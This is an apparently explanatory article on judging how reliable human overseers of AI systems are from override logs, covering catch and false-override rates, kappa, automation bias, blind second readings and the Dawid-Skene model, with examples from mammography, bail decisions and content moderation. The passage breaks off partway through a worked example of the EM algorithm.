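# Estimating how reliable human overseers are from their patterns of disagreement with AI

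## What an override log records, and what it leaves out

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch its output and step in when they judge that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One form is error detection, in which a person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

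In the simplest arrangement, the AI proposes an answer or an action, and one person, the overseer, accepts or overrides it. Software usually stores these decisions in an override log. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes, so someone has to check whether the overseers are reliable, often with the log as the only available evidence.

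Mammography screening in Germany is a fairly clear example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists who could choose to read X-rays in software with an AI "safety net". The radiologist reads first. If she calls the examination unsuspicious and the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspect region, and she either changes her assessment or rejects the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts and overrode the other 1,156 (52%).

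Content moderation works on a far larger scale. Automated systems remove or restrict posts, and moderators or appeals staff uphold or reverse those decisions. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on a user's machine, ask permission before many of their actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of these requests.

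We can't conclude from these figures that the radiologists, at 52%, were wary or that the programmers, at 3%, were careless.

### Catch rate and false-override rate

An overseer can miss the AI's errors or override its correct outputs, so measuring reliability takes two numbers. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer overrides. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer overrides. In signal detection theory, these are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied that theory to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

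A single accuracy figure combines how often an overseer catches errors with how often she overrides correct outputs. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of items and each item has only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. An overseer who accepts everything finishes with 95% accuracy. So does an overseer who catches 95% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. In 2,000 items, she fixes 95 wrong answers and spoils 95 right ones. The first overseer contributes nothing, but the second would be very valuable if she could be taught to leave correct outputs alone.

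Something like this happens in real clinics. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Their counts give these rates for two of the studies:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Catch rate | 66% | 42% |
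| False-override rate | 20% | 5.5% |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% |

The two groups have similar final accuracy, but the knee radiologists corrected 203 AI errors and made 249 correct outputs wrong, which left them less accurate than the AI alone, while the endoscopists corrected 1,199 errors and made 424 correct outputs wrong. Overriding improves accuracy only when *e·s* is larger than (1−*e*)·*f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. When the AI is usually right, even a small false-override rate can outweigh the corrections.

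Signal detection theory goes a step further and separates how well a person tells errors from correct outputs from how ready she is to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for checking AI-assisted work. With Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(s) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(s) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right].$$

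A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to override. The knee radiologists had *d′* = 1.26 and *c* = 0.21, and the endoscopists had *d′* = 1.39 and *c* = 0.90. The two groups therefore discriminated about equally well (pooling the readers makes this rough) and differed mostly in how readily they overrode the AI. Someone looking only at catch rates would have preferred the radiologists. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly points out that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious.

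The threshold can also change with how the AI presents its work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), showing overseers a detailed trace of the AI's procedure multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 2.82 compared with showing no trace. Those overseers were language models, so people may react differently.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Medical studies usually report another pair of measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a rater labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that the rater labels negative. Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive. For example, *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.0% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity for radiologists who looked for fractures with an AI tool available.

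These describe performance against the truth of the item, whereas *s* and *f* describe performance against the correctness of the AI. With two possible answers there is a bridge between them. Catching an AI miss means labelling a truly positive item positive, which draws on the overseer's sensitivity; catching an AI false alarm draws on her specificity. Write π for prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and A and H for the AI and the human. If the overseer's chance of being right depends only on the item's true class, then

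$$e = \pi(1-Se_A) + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_A)$$

$$s = \frac{\pi(1-Se_A)\,Se_H + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_A)\,Sp_H}{e}$$

$$f = \frac{\pi\,Se_A(1-Se_H) + (1-\pi)\,Sp_A(1-Sp_H)}{1-e}$$

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and its overseer has 0.70 and 0.95. At a prevalence of 10%, she catches 87% of the AI's errors and overrides 7% of its correct outputs. At a prevalence of 50%, with the same AI and the same skill, she catches 75% and overrides 16%. Her catch rate falls because most of the AI's errors are now missed positives, which she catches less often than false alarms. A catch rate therefore depends on the person, the AI and the mix of cases, and may change if any of them does.

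Those formulas assume conditional independence, which means that once the true class is fixed, whether one rater errs is unrelated to whether the other does. This is a strong assumption, because a radiologist may well misread the same scans the AI misreads.

### What an override rate can be made of

Every override is either a caught error or a false override. Out of *N* items the AI gets *eN* wrong, and the overseer overrides a share *s* of those. It gets (1−*e*)*N* right, and she overrides a share *f* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

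$$\text{override rate} = e\,s + (1-e)\,f.$$

This equation follows from counting cases and assumes nothing about independence or the number of possible answers. The log supplies the left-hand side, which leaves three unknowns on the right.

An override rate of 3% fits all of these overseers:

| Overseer | *e* | *s* | *f* | Overrides per 1,000 | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with a good AI | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
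| Weak, with a poor AI | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| Overrides at random | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 30 | 124 |

The last column again assumes two possible answers. With more than two, an overseer can replace one wrong answer with another. The random overseer leaves 97 of the AI's 100 errors in place and adds 27 of her own, but she has the same override rate as the perfect overseer.

A longer log would give a more precise override rate, but even a million decisions would not narrow down *s*. Learning the AI's error rate from another source is not enough either. With *e* fixed at 0.10, a 3% override rate fits a careful overseer with *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0, the random one in the table, and a perverse one who catches no errors and overrides 3.3% of the correct outputs.

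Trends in override rates are ambiguous for the same reason. A falling rate may mean that the AI has improved, that the overseers have stopped looking, or that the improvement led them to stop looking. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check rejection and correction rates, but adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and that somebody should also review actual cases.

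When a study has ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the overseer and the AI, every term in the identity can be calculated. In Gurabi and colleagues' study, the radiologists and the AI disagreed on 144 of 1,143 fracture cases in February 2024. The AI was wrong on 68 of the 144 and the radiologists on 76, so *e* = 5.9%, *s* = 100% and *f* = 7.1%. Putting these values into the identity gives the observed disagreement rate of 12.6%.

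The 100% is suspicious, though. Since 68 and 76 add up to 144, there were no cases where both were wrong. The same arithmetic gives eight such cases for November 2023, when the radiologists could not see the AI's output, and one would expect access to the AI to produce more shared errors. A reference standard that treated agreement as correct would produce this pattern, although Gurabi and colleagues describe the standard as a specialist's reading of the images without clinical information. Using the AI was also optional, so some of the 144 disagreements may not strictly be overrides.

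### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many reports skip the override rate and give its complement, raw agreement, or else Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of positive and negative labels.

Suppose an AI and an overseer label 100 scans. Both call 20 positive and 70 negative, and they disagree on the other ten, with each calling five of those positive. Then $p_o$ = 0.90, $p_e$ = 0.625 and κ = 0.73. If the AI was right on every scan, the overseer made ten false overrides. If the overseer was right on every scan, she caught ten AI errors. Kappa is 0.73 in both cases because the formula doesn't include the correct labels. The AI and the overseer may also both be wrong on some of the 90 scans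 where they agree, and kappa would still be 0.73.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common positives are. If two raters agree on 5 positives and 975 negatives out of 1,000 cases and split on the other 20, ten each way, they agree 98% of the time, but κ is only 0.32. Comparing kappas between a screening programme and a specialist clinic is therefore risky, even if the aim is only to compare consistency.

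In published studies, how often radiologists agree with an AI is only loosely related to how often they are correct. In a Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants agreed with the AI on 84% of readings and junior residents on 81%, but when they disagreed with it, the consultants were right 45% of the time and the juniors 33%. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the radiologists' reports differed from the AI's output on 84% of 650 examinations, and a specialist who reviewed those discrepancies sided with the report in all but two.

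Agreement among overseers is no better a guide to their reliability once they all see the same AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between readers rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination with AI assistance. The rise could have come from the seven readers becoming more accurate or from all of them relying on the same AI.

Platforms sometimes measure accuracy in a way that counts errors nobody challenges as correct decisions. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for late 2023, for example, used the share of automated decisions that were upheld, 98.6%, as its indicator of accuracy. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that many people never appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts, and that some groups are more inclined to appeal than others. He argues that counts of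 removals and appeals cannot replace human judgments of whether the decisions were correct.

### Why ground truth is scarce

Usually nobody has the right answers that would fill this gap, partly because establishing them takes expert time. Gurabi and colleagues needed a musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience to establish the truth for 2,317 cases, which covered about four weeks at one hospital.

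It can take years to learn whether an override was correct. Eisemann and colleagues could not say whether the radiologists who rejected alerts were right, and left the question to follow-up after two to three years, when missed cancers would have had time to appear. Even then, the evidence may be available only as group rates. HealthDay (2026) reported on a randomised trial of AI-supported screening that found 1.55 interval cancers (those that surface between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. These rates are useful for judging the programme, but they do not show whether a particular override was correct.

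In other cases, nobody learns whether the decision was right, because the decision removes the evidence. If a user refuses a command, it never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. In the German programme, accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, while a rejected alert led to no further examination unless someone else had raised a suspicion. The log therefore contains outcomes for the suggestions people accept but almost no outcomes for those they reject.

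People sometimes dispute what the right answer is. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews such disputes independently, disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the cases whose content it could examine. People chose which decisions to contest, so neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, but the second shows how often two sets of reviewers can disagree. Labelling can also change within one company. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%, and attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

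But an override log contains more than the override rate. It may show which overseer decided each item, whether two overseers disagreed on the same case, and how often each disagrees with the AI on different kinds of work. Statisticians have long used patterns like these to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers, most famously with the Dawid-Skene model. What more can the pattern of disagreement reveal about *s* and *f* when nobody knows which decisions were right?

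## Collecting judgments before and after overseers see the AI's answer

In a latent-class model such as Dawid-Skene, every item has an unobserved true class, and each rater's label reflects that class with some error. The method works because two raters who judge separately have little reason to agree unless both are right. In an override log, the overseer has usually read the AI's answer before she decides, so her judgment is rarely independent of it.

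Showing overseers the AI's answer before they judge can inflate estimates of their accuracy. Suppose an AI and an overseer are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and err independently. If they judge separately, they agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). An analyst who assumes they are equally accurate can solve *a*² + (1−*a*)² = 0.68 and recover *a* = 0.80. Suppose instead that the overseer sees the AI's answer and switches to it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, regardless of who is right. She gives up as many right answers as wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 80%. But agreement rises to 84%, and the same equation now gives 91% for both of them. If she always switched, the estimate would be 100%, though her accuracy would still be 80%.

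### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person encounters, whether that is the AI's answer or their own initial judgment. Campagner and colleagues call the second case self-anchoring.

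The endoscopists in their colorectal data recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so it is possible to count what the AI's answer changed:

| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (2,865 AI errors) | 52% | 42% |
| False-override rate (7,715 correct AI outputs) | 14% | 5.5% |
| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% |

The "before" rates are those the endoscopists would have had if they had kept their first judgments. Seeing the AI's answer led the endoscopists to abandon 540 correct diagnoses and 827 wrong ones. It made them more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors, and their agreement with the AI rose much more than their accuracy.

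This influence varies too much to correct for with a standard allowance. The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 53% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, while the knee radiologists in the same collection switched in 13%.

### Seven unknowns and three numbers

When there are two possible answers, an override log sorts items into four cells by the AI's answer and the final decision. The four shares add up to 1, so only three of them are free to vary.

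Seven unknown quantities produce them. Prevalence is one, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity are two more. The other four describe the overseer, who may respond differently to each pairing of AI answer and truth. Write $q_{ay}$ for her chance of deciding "yes" when the AI's answer is *a* and the truth is *y*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The share of items on which both say yes is then

$$P(\text{AI yes, final yes}) = \pi\,Se_A\,q_{11} + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_A)\,q_{10},$$

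and the other cells have similar formulas. The catch rate depends on $q_{01}$, her chance of rescuing a positive that the AI missed, and on $1-q_{10}$, her chance of rejecting a false alarm.

Conditional independence would mean that the AI's answer doesn't affect the overseer's decision, so that $q_{11}=q_{01}$ and $q_{10}=q_{00}$. That still leaves five unknowns, two more than the data can determine. An analyst who wrongly treats the final decisions as independent therefore has to add further assumptions to get any estimate. Collecting more items of the same kind won't help. The analyst needs either more readings of each item or a theory of how the overseer uses the AI's answer.

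### Models of an overseer who double-counts evidence

Two papers from 2026 offer such a theory. In Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the human and the AI each see some of the cues in a common pool. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error; call it $\tau_H$ for the human and $\tau_A$ for the AI. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If she knew the overlap and corrected for it, the AI's signal would add a precision of only

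$$\tilde\tau = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A - \lambda^2/\tau_H}.$$

With $\tau_H$ = 4, $\tau_A$ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the AI's signal has a precision of 2 on its own but adds only 0.57 to the precision the overseer already has. An overseer who shows correlation neglect treats the two signals as independent and counts the full 2. For example, a radiologist with this bias takes an AI's agreement as independent confirmation even when both judgments are based on the same shadow on an X-ray.

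Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and tried to estimate it. Each signal is now a log-likelihood ratio, $\ell_H$ or $\ell_A$, which is positive when the evidence favours "yes". The τ's become capabilities, and someone who relies on one signal alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, or 76% when τ = 1. The person decides by the sign of $w_H\ell_H + w_A\ell_A$, with

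$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H-\tau_A\alpha\lambda}{\tau_H-\tau_A\alpha^2\lambda^2}, \qquad w_A = \beta\,\frac{\tau_H(1-\alpha\lambda)}{\tau_H-\tau_A\alpha^2\lambda^2}.$$

α is the overseer's awareness of the overlap, from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full correction), and β is the trust weight, which scales the AI's evidence up or down. An ideal reasoner has α = β = 1. When α = 0, the rule reduces to $\ell_H + \beta\ell_A$.

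Useful AI advice can make a person less accurate if she ignores the overlap between its cues and her own. For example, suppose a person with $\tau_H$ = 1 is right 76.0% of the time, and an AI with $\tau_A$ = 0.5 is right 69% of the time and shares 90% of its cues with her. If she trusts it fully and ignores the overlap, her accuracy falls to 75.3%, whereas an ideal reasoner would lose no accuracy. Lower trust protects her in this case because she double-counts less evidence.

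To estimate these quantities, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. It gave them 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Almost every step of the estimation drew on the answer key:

| Quantity | How they obtained it | Known answers needed? |
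|---|---|---|
| Human signal | Share of first answers that were right at each of three confidence levels (29%, 57%, 79%) | Yes |
| AI signal | The AI's accuracy on that question over up to 50 attempts | Yes |
| Capabilities | Half the gap in average signal between right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Decision weights | Regression of whether the final answer was right on the two signals, separately for each AI | Yes |
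| Trust, awareness and the two overlaps | Solving the four weight equations together | Only through the rows above |

The last step requires two AIs. A person who corrects for overlap gives less weight to an AI that mostly repeats what she already knows, while one who neglects overlap weights both AIs equally.

The trust weight was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. This estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers capped extreme signals. It may also be too low, because workers saw one written response, whose reasoning they could judge, and never saw the AI's average accuracy on the question. That average is therefore an imperfect measure of the signal workers received, and measurement error tends to pull a regression weight towards zero. The other parameters are much less stable.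 Awareness was 0.315 with one measure of the human signal and 1 with another, and the two methods gave different answers about which AI overlapped more with the workers.

An organisation without an answer key could still measure how heavily an overseer relies on the AI. Comparing her first and final answers shows how often she switches. If she also reports a probability before and after seeing the AI's, regressing her final log-odds on her initial log-odds and the AI's gives the decision weights. Whether she relies on the AI too heavily depends on the capabilities and the overlap, which the organisation can't estimate without known answers.

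### Who overrides well

Field studies have had to find some substitute for ground truth, and they chose very different ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. To measure accuracy, they used a panel of five chest specialists who had separately given a probability for each condition, and counted a condition as present when the average exceeded 0.5. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, did make the radiologists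 more accurate.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs even though both came from the same image. The ChatBench workers also gave the AI too little weight, so overseers do not always defer too much. The panel is a reasonable standard, but it measures agreement with experts, so an override based on something all five specialists missed would count as a mistake.

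*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates bail judges by what defendants did after release. Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and could override the recommendation. The law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. A judge might override the recommendation just because she prefers to detain more people, so the researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share.

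The difficulty is that detained defendants have no chance to misbehave. The algorithm would have released some of them, and nobody knows how they would have acted. The researchers got around this by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Since the judges faced similar defendants, extending the line to a 100% release rate suggests 14% for the whole group. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is the study's.)

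Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden at random. These estimates depend heavily on the extrapolation. When the researchers assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could lie anywhere from 0% to 98%. Their main result held under several other extrapolation methods.

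The good and bad judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, which makes them hard to tell apart from an override log. The difference in their performance seems to have come from information outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

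De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a tool that scored the risk in each call display some wrong scores. The researchers could work out what the tool should have displayed and check whether staff followed the wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, call workers used their experience and outside information to pass on cases for a closer look even when the score was low. This is good evidence that people can resist a faulty display, but weaker evidence that their decisions were right for the children, because the study used the tool's own corrected scores as the standard.

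### Three ways to get a blind judgment

A blind judgment is one the overseer records before seeing the AI's answer. An organisation can ask for one on every item and then let the overseer revise it after seeing the answer, have a second overseer judge a random subset blind, or withhold the AI's answer on randomly chosen items.

How much each adds depends on how many readings it gives of the same item. The counts below assume that each item has two possible answers and that, conditional on the true answer, each blind judgment errs independently of the AI and of other people's judgments.

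| What the log holds for each item | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and final decision | 3 | 7 |
| + the overseer's own blind judgment | 7 | 13 |
| + one blind second overseer | 7 | 9 |
| + own blind judgment and one blind second overseer | 15 | 15 |
| + two blind second overseers | 15 | 11 |

Having at least as many numbers as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee an answer. Still, the last two rows suggest that a modest set of extra readings could make the catch rate estimable without an answer key, if the independence assumption holds. Blinding removes the AI's influence on a judgment, but overseers and the AI can still get the same hard cases wrong. Before they saw the AI's answers, the endoscopists were right on 86% of the readings that the AI got right and on only 52% of those it got wrong.

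Asking for a blind judgment on every item shows directly how often each overseer changes her mind, and in which direction. But it takes more of her time, because she has to work through every case unaided, and sparing her that work may have been much of the reason for buying the AI. With safety-net software like that in the German mammography programme, the radiologist already reads first, so collecting blind judgments adds little time.

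Some people worry that writing down an answer makes a person defend it. In one of Campagner and colleagues' studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it in 345 of 519 cases in which the AI was right. But nobody in that study saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from this figure whether committing to an answer made clinicians keep it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this better by running several designs side by side. Some radiologists saw different cases with and without the AI, some saw the same cases again after a break of at least two weeks, and some judged fifty cases without the AI and then again with it. They found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality, although people became faster with practice.

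Adding a blind second overseer doesn't change the normal workflow, and the organisation pays only for the items it samples. Agarwal and colleagues paid teleradiology companies between $7.50 and $13.00 a case. At those prices, 1,000 extra readings would cost $7,500 to $13,000. The sample has to be random. Many organisations already send disputed cases to a second person, but those cases are harder than average, so using them requires correcting for each item's chance of selection.

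Randomly withholding the AI's answer from overseers, while still storing it, is the cleanest way to measure its influence. If overseers match the AI on 75% of items when they can't see its answer and 85% when they can, seeing the answer accounts for the ten-point difference, apart from sampling error. A similar comparison arose unplanned in bail courts, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This kind of comparison doesn't require an answer key, but it doesn't show whether the extra leniency was correct. It also does little to reduce the number of unknowns, because no one judges the same item both with and without the AI.

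Withholding AI help can harm the people whose cases go without it, and the amount of harm varies widely. ChatBench workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with the AI. The radiologists were, on average, no less accurate without AI help.

None of these designs suits every kind of oversight. For example, a programmer deciding whether to approve a coding agent's command has to see the command to judge it. She could write down what she would have done, but many different commands may be acceptable. For work like that, inserting known errors is probably more practical.

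### What the log should hold

Most of this is cheap to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Times at which the overseer opened the item, gave a first judgment, saw the AI's answer and decided | Separates blind judgments from influenced ones |
| First judgment, final decision and her confidence in each | Shows switching and how heavily she weighs the AI |
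| The AI's answer, confidence and version | Separates easy items from hard ones and one system from the next |
| What the screen displayed, including any explanation | Displays can change how readily people object |
| Information she had that the AI lacked | Helps explain justified overrides |
| Active time on the item | Helps identify decisions made without reading |
| A stable code for each overseer | Allows separate error rates for each person |
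| Why the item reached her | Shows whether the sample is random |
| Who first proposed the override | Separates her judgment from a colleague's |

The record should show whether the AI committed to a definite answer. Kong and colleagues had to set aside 685 of their 2,884 matched pairs because the AI had not, and without a field for this, an analyst could mistake such cases for agreements or overrides. The record should also keep the AI's confidence at full resolution. The bail judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6, but one of the underlying scores ran from 0 to 73. The finer score makes it easier to find cases just either side of a cut-off, which are useful for measuring a recommendation's effect. Release rates in that city dropped sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

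The display can have a large effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the language model most affected by the traces wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the most detailed one. If a company redesigns its review screen and the override rate jumps, an analyst without this field might blame the AI or the staff.

Active time is easy to over-interpret. A two-second approval of a long document is suspicious, but a fast decision on a simple X-ray may just mean that the radiologist is skilled. Agarwal and colleagues recorded active time along with every click, and their radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it.

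Organisations are most likely to leave out the last two fields. In the bail study, a pretrial officer recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, almost always to detain, so some overrides that look like the judge's own began with the officer. The routing reason matters even more, because an overseer who receives only the items on which the AI was unsure will see more errors and override more often than an equally good colleague with a random queue.

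## Estimating accuracy from agreement with the Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene developed their model for medical records, where clinicians who assess the same patient often disagree (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979).

In Dawid and Skene's original example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others graded them once, for 315 ratings in total. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these data. They estimated that 37% of the patients belonged in grade 1, and that the first anaesthetist gave such patients a 1 on 86% of readings and a 2 on 10%. Most of the anaesthetists' errors were one grade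 off.

The model also estimates the probability that each patient belongs to each class. For the third patient, who received three 1s and four 2s, the fitted model gives a 61% probability of class 2 and 39% of class 1. A majority vote would have recorded class 2 without showing this uncertainty.

The "true class" here is the grouping of patients that best accounts for the ratings, since nobody established the patients' health independently. The model also treats the first anaesthetist's three readings as separate evidence, although someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it again. For the same reason, an organisation that asks one overseer to review an item twice shouldn't count her as two raters.

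### The error table and the likelihood

The model gives each rater an error table, which holds the chance of each label for each true class. With two classes, the table contains the rater's sensitivity, specificity and their complements. With the anaesthetists' four classes, each person's table has 12 free entries, so the model had to estimate 63 unknowns (60 entries and three prevalences) from 315 ratings.

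The Dawid-Skene model treats the AI as one more rater with its own error table, so the analyst needn't assume that it is better or worse than the people. But the table describes one version of the AI with one set of instructions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that minor choices such as the wording of a prompt or the choice of language model could shift labelling outcomes by 12 to 85 percentage points. If a log spans a model update, it is therefore better to treat the AI as two raters, one before the update and one after.

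Write $y_{ij}$ for the label that rater *j* gives item *i*, $\pi_k$ for the share of items in class *k*, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ for the chance that rater *j* gives label *l* to an item of class *k*. If the raters err independently within each class, the probability of the whole set of labels is

$$L = \prod_{i}\;\sum_{k}\;\pi_k \prod_{j}\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

This is the likelihood, and the estimates are the prevalences and error tables that make it as large as possible.

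For example, suppose 20% of items are truly positive and two overseers judge them blind alongside an AI. (From here on, the subscripts A and B stand for the two overseers.) The analyst can't see any of these values:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Overseer B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| AI | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose that A and the AI say yes to an item and B says no. The probability that an item is positive and gets these answers is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0576, and the probability that it is negative and gets them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0036. The sum, 0.0612, is the item's contribution to the likelihood. Given these answers, the item is 16 times as likely to be positive as negative, so it is positive with probability 94%.

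### Expectation-maximization, step by step

If the analyst knew the true classes, she could simply count each rater's errors. If she knew the error rates, she could calculate how likely each item is to be positive, as above. She knows neither, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give the steps for two classes:

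1. Start with a majority vote, and set each item's weight $w_i$ to 1 if most raters said yes and to 0 otherwise. (Raykar and colleagues start from the share of raters who said yes, which works similarly.)
2. Estimate the prevalence and every rater's error rates as if the weights were correct:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i, \qquad Se_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad Sp_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}.$$

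3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is positive, and make that its new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

After the first round, an item can count as 94% positive and 6% negative. The table shows how often each pattern would occur in 10,000 items from the example, ignoring sampling error, and the weight each pattern has once the algorithm converges.

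| Overseer A | Overseer B | AI | Items | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 868 | 0.995 |
| yes | no | yes | 612 | 0.94 |
| no | yes | yes | 292 | 0.74 |
| yes | yes | no | 132 | 0.73 |
| no | no | yes | 828 | 0.17 |
| yes | no | no | 388 | 0.16 |
| no | yes | no | 708 | 0.03 |
| no | no | no | 6,172 | 0.003 |

The majority says yes on the first four patterns, or 1,904 items. Overseer A said yes on 1,612 of these, so her first estimated sensitivity is 0.847. The next rounds give these sensitivities and prevalences:

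| | Overseer A | Overseer B | AI | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.847 | 0.679 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| After one reweighting | 0.829 | 0.628 | 0.918 | 0.189 |
| After two | 0.823 | 0.615 | 0.914 | 0.191 |
| After three | 0.819 | 0.611 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
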